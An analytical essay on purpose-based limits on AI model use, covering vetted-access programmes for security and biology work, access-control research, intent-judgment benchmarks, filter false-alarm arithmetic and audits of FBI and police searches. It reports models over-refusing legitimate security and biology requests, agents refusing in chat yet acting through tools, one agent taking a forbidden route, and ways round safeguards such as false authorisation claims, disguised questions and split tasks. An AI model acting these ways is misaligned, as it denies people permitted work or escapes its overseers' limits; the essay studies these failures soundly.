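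Anthropic has to rely more on trust when a security firm runs tests for customers. Suppose the hospital hires such a firm instead of using its own team. The firm would apply for Red Team Access and then for approval of its testing service. It would have to explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and a named company officer would have to sign off. The listed requirements don't include customers' names, whereas US law requires a reseller of credit reports to tell its supplier who each end user is. Anthropic approves how the firm works and then lets it decide whose networks to test, so the approval process would not reveal the mistake if the firm accepted a client who did not own the network.

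### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme for security work grew out of Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI described in May 2026 as "an identity and trust-based framework". Besides the request for a working exploit described earlier, OpenAI illustrated its levels of access with a request to run the exploit against a live server and make the server report its operating system. GPT-5.5 on an ordinary vetted account offered to help check for the flaw without exploiting it. The more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack and broke into a test server.

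The request gave the server's address but no evidence that the user owned the server or had permission to attack it. OpenAI relied instead on its stricter vetting of the people who could use GPT-5.5-Cyber.

The current programme, Daybreak Trusted Access, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive tasks such as reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red covers advanced authorised security assessments and controlled research into vulnerabilities. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but Red is for organisations, with exceptions for a few individuals.

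OpenAI combines a purpose rule with a capability rule, so the same purpose gives a user less access to more dangerous models. A malware analyst with Blue approval gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra, a stronger model, treats the same analyst like any member of the public. The analyst's organisation needs Red approval to relax Astra's safeguards and a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

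The setting that relaxes the safeguards for a request is off by default, and OpenAI advises administrators to enable it only for the employees who need it. A user who turns it on is effectively claiming to be doing authorised security work, but doesn't have to identify the job or the target. When an organisation uses GPT-6 Cyber through the API, requests must also come from a network address on an approved list. This resembles the hospital's list of 40 addresses, except that it restricts where requests come from instead of which systems the user may attack. It makes a stolen password less useful, but it doesn't stop the tester from attacking the clinic across town.

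OpenAI bans sharing Daybreak access, which includes reselling it, building it into a product and passing outsiders' requests through it. OpenAI directs firms with outside customers to a separate partner programme. Users may test someone else's system with the owner's explicit permission. The rules are less clear about whether a security firm's own staff may test a client's network, because the client has given permission but OpenAI also limits Daybreak to internal use. Anthropic's managed services category addresses this case more directly.

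OpenAI doesn't promise access to everyone with an acceptable purpose. It also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which would favour the maintainer of a popular web server over a shop that wants to test its own website. The FCRA similarly lets credit bureaus refuse a report to someone with a permitted purpose.

### Biology

Biologists have even more trouble showing their purpose in a request, because many treatments begin with something harmful. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure collapse.

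When Anthropic launched Fable 5, an automated filter blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to Opus 5, a model less capable in biology. In August 2026 the company narrowed the filter so that Fable 5 could answer more everyday questions about health and science. It kept blocking dual-use requests, which read the same whether the user intends good or harm, in fields including virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists therefore still couldn't use Fable 5 for their research.

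Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Approval in one field does not carry over to another, so a hospital approved to write exploits under the Cyber Verification Program still faces the ordinary restrictions on virology.

OpenAI gives biologists access in several ways. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. It offers separate access to GPT-Rosalind for the most advanced work. For its mainline models, the terms of use are in a contract addendum published with OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

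The addendum lists permitted purposes much as a statute would. They include biomedical research, public health, vaccine and diagnostic development, computational biology, biosafety, regulatory compliance, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which would presumably cover an investor assessing a biotech company. Some entries are as vague as the purposes that European regulators rejected. For example, "laboratory research support" could describe almost anything a laboratory does.

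But the customer may use the programme only for activities described in its approved application. If a laboratory wrote "designing antibodies against influenza", using the model to make a bacterium resistant to antibiotics would clearly fall outside its approval. If it wrote "infectious disease research", it could argue that both projects were covered. How strict the rule is therefore depends on the wording OpenAI's reviewers accept in each application.

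The purpose must also fit the institution's mission, so the identity check provides some evidence of purpose. A cancer institute that asks for help with tumours is more believable than a law firm that asks for the same thing. But the check does not stop a cancer researcher from using the access for a private project, just as the bank's lending business did not stop an employee from looking up a former spouse.

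OpenAI tries to deal with insiders by, in effect, making the customer's laboratory a second check on who gets access. The addendum contains warranties, which are promises that make the customer liable if they are untrue. In them, the customer can confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls such as periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for insider threats.

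The customer must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse or unauthorised access, or any breach of the terms. This lets OpenAI act quickly if the laboratory is honest. But a laboratory that reports itself risks losing access without a refund, so it has a reason to dismiss unusual requests as harmless. Failing to report would be another breach, but OpenAI could act on it only after finding out.

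An indemnity clause requires the customer to cover what OpenAI owes third parties as a result of someone using the customer's login in breach of the terms. The clause covers "any use" of the login, so a laboratory might have to pay for what a thief did with it. The only stated exception is for government bodies that are legally barred from accepting such a clause.

The indemnity provides half of the arrangement suggested earlier for resellers, because it lets OpenAI recover its costs from the customer. The addendum doesn't itself give victims any right to sue OpenAI. A university laboratory could perhaps pay for a contained accident, but only a small part of the cost of an epidemic, so OpenAI can't rely on an indemnity for the harms that worry it most.

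### How the programmes compare with credit-report law

The programmes have all the parts of a purpose rule, but they replace some of the FCRA's legal duties with contracts and company discretion.

| Part | US credit-report law | Anthropic's security programme | OpenAI's programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Purposes set by Congress | Types of work in each tier, with some bans in every tier | Types of work in Blue and Red; for biology, the approved application |
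| Certification | Customer certifies its purposes once or for each report | Applicant describes its work; in-house testers confirm that someone authorises each test | Applicant describes its work; Daybreak users turn on a setting for requests |
| Vetting | Reasonable effort to verify identity and purpose | Identity for everyone; credentials for Red Team; review with the US government for Specialized | Identity, intended use and risk; biology applicants may have to send more documents |
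| Onward use | Reseller names the end user and purpose | Separate approval for each service or product | Daybreak bans resale and customer access |
| Record | Supplier must be able to tell people who obtained their reports | Anthropic keeps data by default | Approval for Daybreak does not exempt a customer from data retention |
| Penalty | Fines, lawsuits and prison | Reduced or lost access | Lost access; for biology, also an indemnity |
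| Appeal | A refused customer has no right to a report | Reapply after seven days; report wrongly blocked requests | Report wrongly blocked Daybreak requests to support |

AI companies' usage records differ from credit bureaus' records mainly in who can use them. People have a right to ask credit bureaus for information, but a clinic has no similar right to ask Anthropic or OpenAI whether a customer used a model against its network. Anthropic keeps data on the use of Mythos models for 30 days by default and is developing a way to run the monitoring inside a customer's own systems. Either way, the clinic has to rely on someone else to notice an attack.

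The appeals are also limited. An applicant whom Anthropic turns down may reapply after a week, ideally with better evidence. This helps an honest firm that uploaded the wrong certificate, but it could also help persistent fraudsters, like those the US Info Search manager saw return within a week with the same credentials. How much it helps them depends on whether Anthropic's reviewers compare the new application with the old one. Approved users can fill in a form to tell Anthropic that a model wrongly refused them, and staff review the individual block. OpenAI's support team takes similar reports. Both processes can correct a filter, but neither gives the user an independent review.

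### Purpose is only part of the decision

Anthropic's earlier October rules listed reasons why an organisation might not get access. Some were about purpose, such as having a main business outside defensive security. Others would count against an organisation even if all its planned uses were acceptable. Anthropic considers whether a government could force the organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because those customers might use the capabilities for other purposes.

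A firm that wanted only to protect a police department's email could therefore face more doubt than one protecting a supermarket's email. That makes sense if Anthropic cannot track what happens after it grants access, but it means the firm is judged partly on its customers instead of its stated purpose. Governments have sometimes relied even less on purpose. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026, during the US restrictions on Anthropic's models, OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to selected partners approved by the US government.

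The programmes also cover only a small part of what people do with these models. Users don't have to certify a purpose before asking Claude to plan a holiday, write a contract or review their own code for mistakes. Anthropic advises approved companies to give restricted access only to the staff who need it and leave everyone else on the ordinary service. Its general usage policy still applies in every tier.

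Limiting access to a small number of organisations keeps vetting manageable. Project Glasswing had roughly 200 organisations after its expansion, few enough for a reviewer to study each in depth, while ChoicePoint had more than 50,000 customers to vet. If each Glasswing organisation filled one 25-person team in Specialized Access, the teams would include about 5,000 people. If every user of a chatbot had to prove a purpose, the vetting would almost certainly become a form that people clicked through.

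### Figures on approvals and mistakes

The companies have published a few figures on how often their safeguards intervene. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 handed biology requests to another model about 85 per cent less often after the August update. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic also expected Opus 5's safeguards to intervene about 85 per cent less often than Fable 5's.

These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting numbers. If Fable 5 had handed over 200 of every 1,000 biology requests, a cut of 85 per cent would leave 30, compared with three if it had handed over 20. The biology figure also counts every request that Fable 5 handed over, including those that Anthropic meant to block, so it doesn't measure mistakes. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally caught dangerous and dual-use requests, but it gave no error rate for that check in the announcement.

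Neither Anthropic's guide to the Cyber Verification Program nor OpenAI's guide to Daybreak gives the number of approvals, refusals or removals. High demand is delaying Red Team reviews, but that could mean hundreds of applicants or tens of thousands. Anthropic also warns approved users to expect some of their work to be wrongly blocked, but doesn't estimate how much.

Without these counts, outsiders can't judge how well the vetting works. Removals matter to other companies too. When the FTC penalises a data broker, competitors can read about the case. But if Anthropic removed a security firm for attacking the clinic, its published rules wouldn't require it to warn OpenAI, and the firm could apply for Daybreak Red the same day.

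## Can anyone tell what a request is really for?

Vetting shows who a customer is, but a purpose rule also applies to each request, and a request rarely shows why someone made it. Content is easier to check. If a rule forbids a model from explaining how to make nerve gas, a checker can tell from the answer alone whether the model broke it. If a rule allows exploits only for authorised tests, a checker could read the whole conversation and still not know, because the hospital's tester and a ransomware gang can type the same words with different plans for the exploit.

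### Purpose as a label

Database designers faced this problem long before chatbots. *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2004) describes a database that releases data according to what the user wants it for, an approach called purpose-based access control. Each item carries a list of allowed purposes and a list of prohibited ones, and users must state a purpose with every query.

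The purposes form a tree. "Marketing", for example, divides into direct marketing and marketing by third parties, and each of those divides into email, post and so on. Suppose a customer allows a shop to use their address for anything except third-party marketing. An employee who asks for the address for shipping or direct marketing gets it, but one who gives the purpose as just "marketing" does not, because that includes third-party marketing.

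The hard part is finding out the user's purpose, since comparing it with the permitted purposes is quick and mechanical. Byun and colleagues had users type their purpose at the end of the query, and admitted that this "requires complete trust on the users". They also considered tying each application to one purpose, since a program that prints shipping labels can do little else. They ruled this out for complex applications that use data for several purposes, and few applications serve more purposes than a general-purpose AI model.

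Their other idea was to infer the purpose from context. If someone in the shipping department uses the shipping application during working hours to look up an address, they are probably shipping something. *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (Kabir, Wang and Bertino, 2011) presents a later model that checks purposes against the user's attributes and circumstances. This makes lying harder, but a shipping clerk could still use the application during working hours to look up a former spouse's address.

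Developers have since added purpose-based controls to several widely used databases, including PostgreSQL and MongoDB, according to *Messaging with Purpose Limitation* (2021). A hospital could use them to release health data for a patient's treatment but not for drug research. These controls work well against honest mistakes, such as a researcher querying records that patients provided only for their own care.

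### Purpose as part of a plan

A purpose label is useful only if someone can say what would make it true. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) say that an action is for a purpose when a person chooses it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose. The action is still for that purpose if the plan fails, and an action that happens to help with a purpose is not necessarily for it.

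They tested this definition on 187 people, using a hospital policy that allowed staff to share medical records only for treatment. In one story, a case worker shared a record to treat the patient, but the treatment failed. Ninety-five per cent said the case worker had obeyed the policy. In another, the case worker wanted only to cut costs, but the treatment succeeded, and 71 per cent said the case worker had broken the policy. The stories stated the case worker's plan, which may have encouraged people to judge by it.

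To make the definition precise, Tschantz and colleagues used a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of planning. It lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability of each result. Every action also gets a score, r, for how much it serves the purpose. Later scores count for less, so each step of delay multiplies them by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Someone planning for the purpose chooses actions that maximise the expected value of

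r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and leaves out any step that adds nothing.

The main example is a physician who works at a hospital and also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. The physician takes a patient's X-ray and sends it to the practice. The hospital allows this only for treatment, and an auditor suspects that the physician wanted the fee. In the model, a diagnosis scores 12. The physician has a 90 per cent chance of making one directly from the X-ray. Otherwise the practice must analyse it, which works 80 per cent of the time.

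Suppose the log shows that the physician sent the X-ray away even though it was clear. If γ is 0.9, an immediate diagnosis is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, while sending the X-ray away first reduces that to 0.81 × 12 = 9.72. The best plan for treating the patient excludes the referral, so the physician broke the rule. This assumes that a second opinion would not have improved the diagnosis.

Now suppose the X-ray was unclear. A physician who cared only about the patient would have sent it to the practice, and so would one who cared only about the fee, so the auditor cannot tell from the log which physician this was. Tschantz and colleagues therefore consider it "practically impossible" to prove that someone obeyed such a rule. They add that this matters less than it seems, since the physician at least did what an honest colleague would have done.

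A list of banned purposes reverses what an auditor can prove. Suppose the hospital prohibited only referrals for profit. If no profit-seeker would have produced the physician's log, the auditor could conclude that the physician had obeyed. But the auditor could conclude nothing from a log that fit a plan for profit, because it might fit an innocent plan too. An auditor can therefore clear some people under a banned-use list but rarely convict anyone, whereas a permitted-use list lets the auditor catch some offenders but clear almost nobody. Adding purposes to a permitted-use list also makes a breach harder to prove, because the auditor has to rule out every permitted purpose.

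If the hospital's security tester asks an AI model for an exploit for software the hospital doesn't run, the request is very unlikely to be part of a plan to test the hospital's systems. If the hospital does run the software, the request fits the test, but it also fits a plan to sell the exploit. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) adds a check on whether the stated purpose can still be achieved. A request for an exploit to use in a test that ended last week would fail that check.

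These checks need facts from outside the conversation. The auditor had to know that the X-ray was clear, and an AI company would have to know what software the hospital runs and when the test ends. The checks can also be slow. Tschantz and colleagues' program, which they had not tried to make fast, took up to 70 minutes to check one log in a simulation with only three patients.

### How well models judge intent

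An AI model has to judge a request's purpose within seconds, usually from the conversation alone. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how well 20 models do this. They wrote 115 sets of requests, each with a benign, a malicious and a dual-use version of the same task, and reworded each dual-use request four times without changing its meaning.

On average, the models answered all five wordings of a dual-use request safely in 53 per cent of the sets and unsafely in 21 per cent. In 25 per cent, whether the answer was safe depended on the wording, even though the rewording didn't change what the user wanted. These percentages are approximate because another AI model graded the answers, and it disagreed with human graders most often on dual-use requests.

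The researchers also asked each model what kind of answer would suit the dual-use requests it had handled unsafely. Some models, notably GPT-5.4, often recognised that they should have limited their answer or refused. General answers that stayed on the original topic were unsafe 58 per cent of the time, slightly more often than direct answers. Answers that turned the request into a safer task were unsafe only 19 per cent of the time.

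Models can do better when the request reveals the intention. *Lumen-bench* (2026) paired harmful tasks with legitimate ones, such as paying a bribe and paying an authorised invoice. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 of its legitimate tasks and did nothing harmful in the paired ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did nothing harmful, but partly because it did less overall, completing only 61 of its legitimate tasks. Neither result shows that a model could recognise a bribe if the user called it an invoice.

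### Honest users and false pretexts

Refusals are easier to interpret when every user is known to be honest. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2 per cent of them overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o refused 10.2 per cent and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6 per cent. Newer models may do better, but the pattern of refusals is still informative.

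The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of requests without them. They were least helpful with some of the most important work, refusing 43.8 per cent of requests about making systems harder to attack.

The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6 per cent of requests that didn't mention authorisation. When the researchers removed the claims from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7 per cent. The claims themselves therefore seem to have made the models more likely to refuse, rather than just the sensitivity of what students were asking for.

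Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as suspect because attackers often make them falsely. Attackers have posed as authorised testers, and anyone can type "I'm a security researcher". The researchers see the models' reaction as a failure, and for the students it was, but a model that accepted every claim of authorisation would be worse. Such a claim is useful only if someone has checked it outside the conversation, which the verified-access programmes try to do.

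In biology, models from the same company can differ widely. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked Claude models to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83 per cent of the toxin sequences and 38 per cent of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished the two much better, refusing 76 per cent of the toxins but only 7 per cent of the harmless sequences. Even so, screening toxins is a safety task, and a laboratory checking orders for dangerous material would need answers about the toxin sequences, which both models usually refused.

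*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a request by its content instead of guessing at the user's intentions. The criteria are how much the request would contribute to an attack, how much damage could follow, how much it would help defenders, how often legitimate users need such help, and how technically complex it is. This would probably make decisions more consistent, since users couldn't change the result by claiming good intentions. But a hospital and a gang would get the same answer to the same request, so the framework restricts AI by capability instead of by purpose.

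The content of a request can also be misleading, because an attacker can split a harmful task into parts that each look innocent. A checker who sees only one part may find nothing to object to.

### Keeping a model to one subject

If judging each request is difficult, a company could instead offer an assistant that handles only one subject. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) used written instructions to turn each of 20 open-weight models into 21 narrow assistants. They tested whether each assistant answered questions within its subject and refused everything else. The off-topic questions were harmless exam questions, some asked plainly and others rewritten to look relevant.

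| Model | On-topic questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99% | 99% | 29% |
| Mistral 24B | 73% | over 99% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | nearly 100% | 70% | 4% |

Qwen-3 was almost perfect at staying on its subject until it faced disguised off-topic questions. Mistral caught many more of the disguised questions but also refused about a quarter of the questions it was supposed to answer. Reminding the models of their instructions helped considerably. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and better ones may be harder to fool. But even a cybersecurity assistant that refused every off-topic question would still have to decide which cybersecurity questions came from attackers.

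A company can confine a product more reliably by limiting what it can do than by judging the purpose of each request. Anthropic requires such limits on the constrained products that approved firms offer to customers. Disguising a request doesn't help if the product can't return the answer.

### When an agent writes the requests

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. If the hospital's tester asks an agent to test 40 addresses, it may write hundreds of its own requests and pass some to other models. One request might be for an explanation of an error message, and another for code to exploit a flaw.

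The purpose still belongs to the tester, who certified it and decided what the agent should do. The agent's requests share that purpose if they are part of a plan for the test. Tschantz and colleagues' definition may be easier to apply to an agent than to the physician, because an agent often writes down its plan. However, a second model that receives only the request for an exploit has no information about the hospital, so each request would have to include the same details as one that a reseller passes on.

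What an agent writes may also differ from what it does. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts, comparing their chat replies with their tool calls, the instructions a model uses to operate other software. The models often refused a request in chat but carried it out when they had a tool, in the worst cases for 66 per cent of the requests they had refused. A gatekeeper therefore needs to check an agent's actions as well as its words. Even when a tester's purpose is honest, the agent may not stay within it. *ScopeBench* (2026) describes an agent that tried the permitted routes to its goal and, when they failed, took a forbidden one.

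Restricting what an agent can reach may be easier than judging every request it writes. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) traces this idea to purpose-based databases. It describes a recent system, AirGapAgent, that gives an agent only the personal data its task needs. The hospital could similarly run its agent on a network connection that reaches only the 40 addresses. An attack on the clinic across town would then fail whether the tester, the agent or a thief attempted it. The restriction wouldn't stop someone from copying an exploit and using it elsewhere.

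### Why most warnings are wrong

Even a filter that is usually right can produce mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are impermissible. A filter catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

- Correct flags: 95% × 100 = 95
- Wrong flags: 1% × 999,900 = 9,999
- Total: 10,094

About one in 106 flags is correct. If the company blocks everything the filter flags, it turns away 9,999 honest requests to stop 95 bad ones, and five bad ones still get through. If staff instead review each flag for five minutes, they need about 840 hours, and they may well start dismissing flags automatically after a hundred false alarms in a row.

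Catching more bad requests would barely improve these odds, because catching every one would add only five correct flags. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the filter wrongly flagged only 0.01 per cent of honest requests, it would raise about 100 wrong flags, and nearly half of all flags would be right.

Some real filters wrongly flag much less than 1 per cent of requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic filter that looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A first stage that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. In a trial on live traffic, the filter flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges, compared with 0.38 per cent for an earlier system. On a million requests, that would be 500 flags instead of 3,800. If 95 of those 500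 were correct, that would be about one in five.

That filter's task is easier than a purpose filter's, because very few people have a good reason to ask for detailed help with such weapons, while many have good reasons to ask for an exploit. A second filter would help a purpose rule less than the arithmetic suggests, because both filters would be judging the same words. If a tester and a thief would word a request the same way, the second filter is likely to make the same mistake as the first.

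The rate of false alarms also depends on who is using the model. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured how much more often filters blocked harmful text than harmless text. When the harmless text was ordinary, the gap was 80 percentage points for one text filter and 87 for another, but these gaps fell to 71 and 22 points when the harmless text was hard to tell from harmful text. Security professionals routinely send harmless requests that are hard to tell from harmful ones, so a filter that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the general public's requests could flag far more of theirs.

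Counting flags by account can help. At the rates above, an attacker who sends 20 impermissible requests would trigger about 19 flags, while an ordinary user who sends 20 honest ones would trigger 0.2 on average. But a malware analyst might trigger as many as the attacker. The attacker could also spread the requests over 20 accounts, though vetting makes that harder because each account needs a convincing identity.

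Vetting also changes the calculation itself. Suppose that 900,000 of the million requests come from vetted users and only 10 of those are impermissible. The other 100,000 come from unvetted users and include the remaining 90 bad requests. The same filter would then produce these averages:

| Users | Requests | Impermissible requests | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
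| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Unvetted | 100,000 | 90 | 85.5 | 999 | 7.9% |
| Vetted | 900,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 9,000 | 0.1% |

A flag is now more than eight times as likely to be right when the user is unvetted, but even less reliable than before when the user is vetted, because so few vetted users mean harm. The company could therefore reasonably stop blocking vetted users' requests based on the filter alone. That would remove 9,000 of the 9,999 wrong blocks, but it would let through about 15 bad requests instead of five. The company would at least know whose accounts 10 of those 15 came from.

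Narrow certifications would be more useful for vetted users than another attempt to infer their intent, because software that checks each target against the hospital's 40 addresses would raise very few false alarms.

These benefits depend on how well the vetting works. If it is as careless as ChoicePoint's, impostors will pass, and the company will no longer block their requests. If impostors sent 50 of the 100 bad requests, all 50 would get through, ten times as many as the filter missed when it covered everyone. This is a good reason to keep blocking the most dangerous requests even from vetted users, as Anthropic does with ransomware.

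## What would an audit of purposes need?

An auditor who reads the record a week after a request has more time than a filter and can look up facts outside the conversation, such as whether the hospital runs the software its tester asked about. An audit can't undo an attack, but it can catch misuse by a vetted user whom a filter would let through.

The FTC made ChoicePoint audit its customers, but two systems that US investigators search provide better public evidence. FBI staff search intercepted messages in one, and police officers search photographs of licence plates in the other. Both require reasons for searches, and outsiders have examined many of those reasons.

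### The FBI's searches for Americans

Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It let US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The collection also included messages from Americans in touch with those foreigners, and FBI staff could search it for a particular American by name, phone number or email address.

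*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2025) describes a rule that limits searches by purpose and also requires evidence. Staff must be looking for foreign intelligence, must have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and must word the search so that it doesn't bring up much else.

For the first decade, the FBI didn't make its staff record why a search for an American met these conditions, although the other three agencies with access to the data did. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme, found that the FBI's repeated improper searches violated the statute and the Constitution, and criticised the missing explanations. From 2019 the FBI required staff to give a justification before they could read the results, but they could pick one from a drop-down menu.

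Justice Department lawyers found more improper searches in 2020 and 2021. Staff had searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the US Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, in each case without specific facts to justify the search. In 2021 the court doubted that choosing from a menu amounted to a written statement of facts. The FBI had also reported that, over three months, it made no searches for Americans solely to find evidence of a crime, a claim the court said "strains credulity".

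The FBI replaced the menu with a box in which staff had to write their own explanation of the facts. Some staff found ways to read the results without filling in the box, so from September 2023 they had to write the explanation before running the search. In April 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly all searches for Americans in advance, and the Justice Department to audit every one within 180 days.

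Among the searches the department's lawyers reviewed, the share that failed the three conditions fell from about 9.4 per cent in 2021 to 3.1 per cent in 2022, and to less than 1 per cent in the year after the 2024 law. In that last year, the lawyers reviewed about 9,089 searches for Americans and found 127 that broke a rule. Of those, 68 failed the three conditions. Staff made typing errors in 37 of the 68, forgot to narrow the search as planned in 13, and didn't have enough facts to justify the search in 18.

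Written reasons probably helped, since they made staff think about the rule and gave auditors something to check. But the FBI changed so much in a few years that the DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not try to measure the effect of each reform. Prior approval occasionally failed. One user correctly noted on a form that seven searches about the news media needed the deputy director's approval, but the reviewing lawyer didn't remind the user to get it, and the searches went ahead without that approval.

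### Why a lower count doesn't prove compliance

The number of searches fell even faster than the error rate. The table combines figures from the inspector general with the latest count in the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. The FBI counts each search term once, however often its staff use it.

| December to November | FBI search terms for Americans |
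|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 852,894 |
| 2020–21 | 2,964,643 |
| 2021–22 | 119,383 |
| 2022–23 | 57,094 |
| 2023–24 | 5,518 |
| 2024–25 | 7,413 |

One investigation of foreign hackers caused most of the rise in searches in 2020–21. Much of the fall that followed probably came from a change to a default setting. Until mid-2021, the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in a search unless the user excluded it, so staff often searched it by accident. Afterwards they had to choose to include it. The change protected Americans' privacy, but the lower count doesn't show whether the remaining searches were proper. The Record reported that a senior FBI official had acknowledged that the 2023 count didn't show what proportion of searches complied.

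A lower count may also mean that staff have stopped making useful searches. Several officials told the inspector general that they worried about missing threats. They blamed the paperwork, repeated questions from auditors, and fear of the penalties for an improper search, which some staff called "FISA jail". This evidence is second-hand, because none of the staff interviewed said they were personally reluctant to search.

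The most serious problem is that the FBI didn't count every search. Its main system had a filter that let staff pick out one participant in a target's communications and read that person's messages. Justice Department lawyers learned of the filter in August 2024 and later concluded that each use of it was a separate search. The system didn't record those uses, so staff had given no reasons for them and auditors had nothing to review. The lawyers thought most of these searches would have met the three conditions, because each one narrowed an earlier search, but they couldn't check. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and restored it later that year, after changing the system to record each use.

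The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) argues that the true number of searches in 2024 is therefore probably unknowable. The Center, which wants Congress to require warrants for these searches, also cites press reports that the court found a similar filter still in use in March 2026, this time at the NSA and CIA as well as the FBI. If so, the count for 2025 is incomplete too. The American Prospect (2026) reports that the court ordered the agencies to re-engineer such tools.

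In the same month, the government published a compliance rate of 98.9 per cent in *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026). The rate covers searches that the FBI had identified as searches for Americans and that Justice Department lawyers had reviewed, so a search that the FBI never identified could not lower it.

Outsiders still can't judge how serious the latest problem is. The government was withholding the court's opinion in late October, as Laperruque (2026) complained in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* EPIC has sued to obtain the opinion. *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (McKinney, 2026) reports that the statutory authority for Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but EPIC says the court's order keeps the programme running.

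### Police searches of licence plates

Flock Safety sells police departments roadside cameras that record every passing vehicle. Departments can search one another's cameras, and about 75 per cent of Flock's police customers share their data nationally, according to the ACLU of Oregon, a civil liberties group. Flock prompts an officer to enter a reason for the search, a case number or both. Every department whose cameras the officer searches can see the entry in its own audit log.

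This makes the logs unusually hard to keep secret, because an outsider who can't get them from one department can ask another. Reporters at 404 Media and elsewhere obtained logs from local departments and found thousands of searches with reasons such as "immigration", "deportee" and "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency responsible for deportations). The ACLU's *Flock's Aggressive Expansions* reports that local officers had run many of these searches on ICE's behalf. The officer with the account was therefore not always the end user, which is also a problem when credit reports are resold.

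EFF, a digital rights group, analysed the logs and found that more than 80 police agencies had run hundreds of searches between June 2024 and October 2025 that used slurs or stereotypes about Romani people, often without mentioning a crime. It also found that 19 agencies had run dozens of searches connected with the "No Kings" protests. In 2026 EFF examined millions of searches and concluded that police use had gone well beyond specific investigations, which it blames on the lack of a warrant requirement.

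The logs exposed these officers because the officers had typed roughly what they were doing. An officer who typed "investigation" for the same search would have left almost no evidence, and many officers type "investigation" or "crime".

A case in Johnson County, Texas, shows what an auditor can learn from the reason given for a search and what requires other evidence. In 2025 EFF reported that an official there had run two searches with the note "had an abortion, search for female". The second reached 83,345 cameras in 6,809 networks. The sheriff said deputies had been looking for a missing woman out of concern for her safety. EFF later obtained documents and court records showing that the deputies had opened a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus", recorded evidence that the woman had ended her own pregnancy, and asked prosecutors about charging her. The note gave EFF grounds to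 question the search, but EFF needed the case records to contradict the sheriff. If the official had typed "missing person", probably nobody would have asked for those records.

In June 2025 Flock introduced a tool that it said would block searches for impermissible reasons, such as abortion-related searches in states that forbid sharing data for them. Officers discovered that it accepted "investigation" and "hehehe" as reasons, according to the ACLU of South Dakota. Flock then replaced the text box with a drop-down menu. Four years earlier, the FBI had replaced a menu with a text box because a menu choice gave auditors no facts. Although a menu prevents nonsense entries and a text box allows detail, officers can lie in either, and detecting a lie requires comparing the entry with the case.

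An officer can copy the number of a genuine case into an unrelated search, as EFF points out. So although a case number seems more reliable because it refers to something outside the log, an auditor would still have to open the case file and check whether the car was connected to the case.

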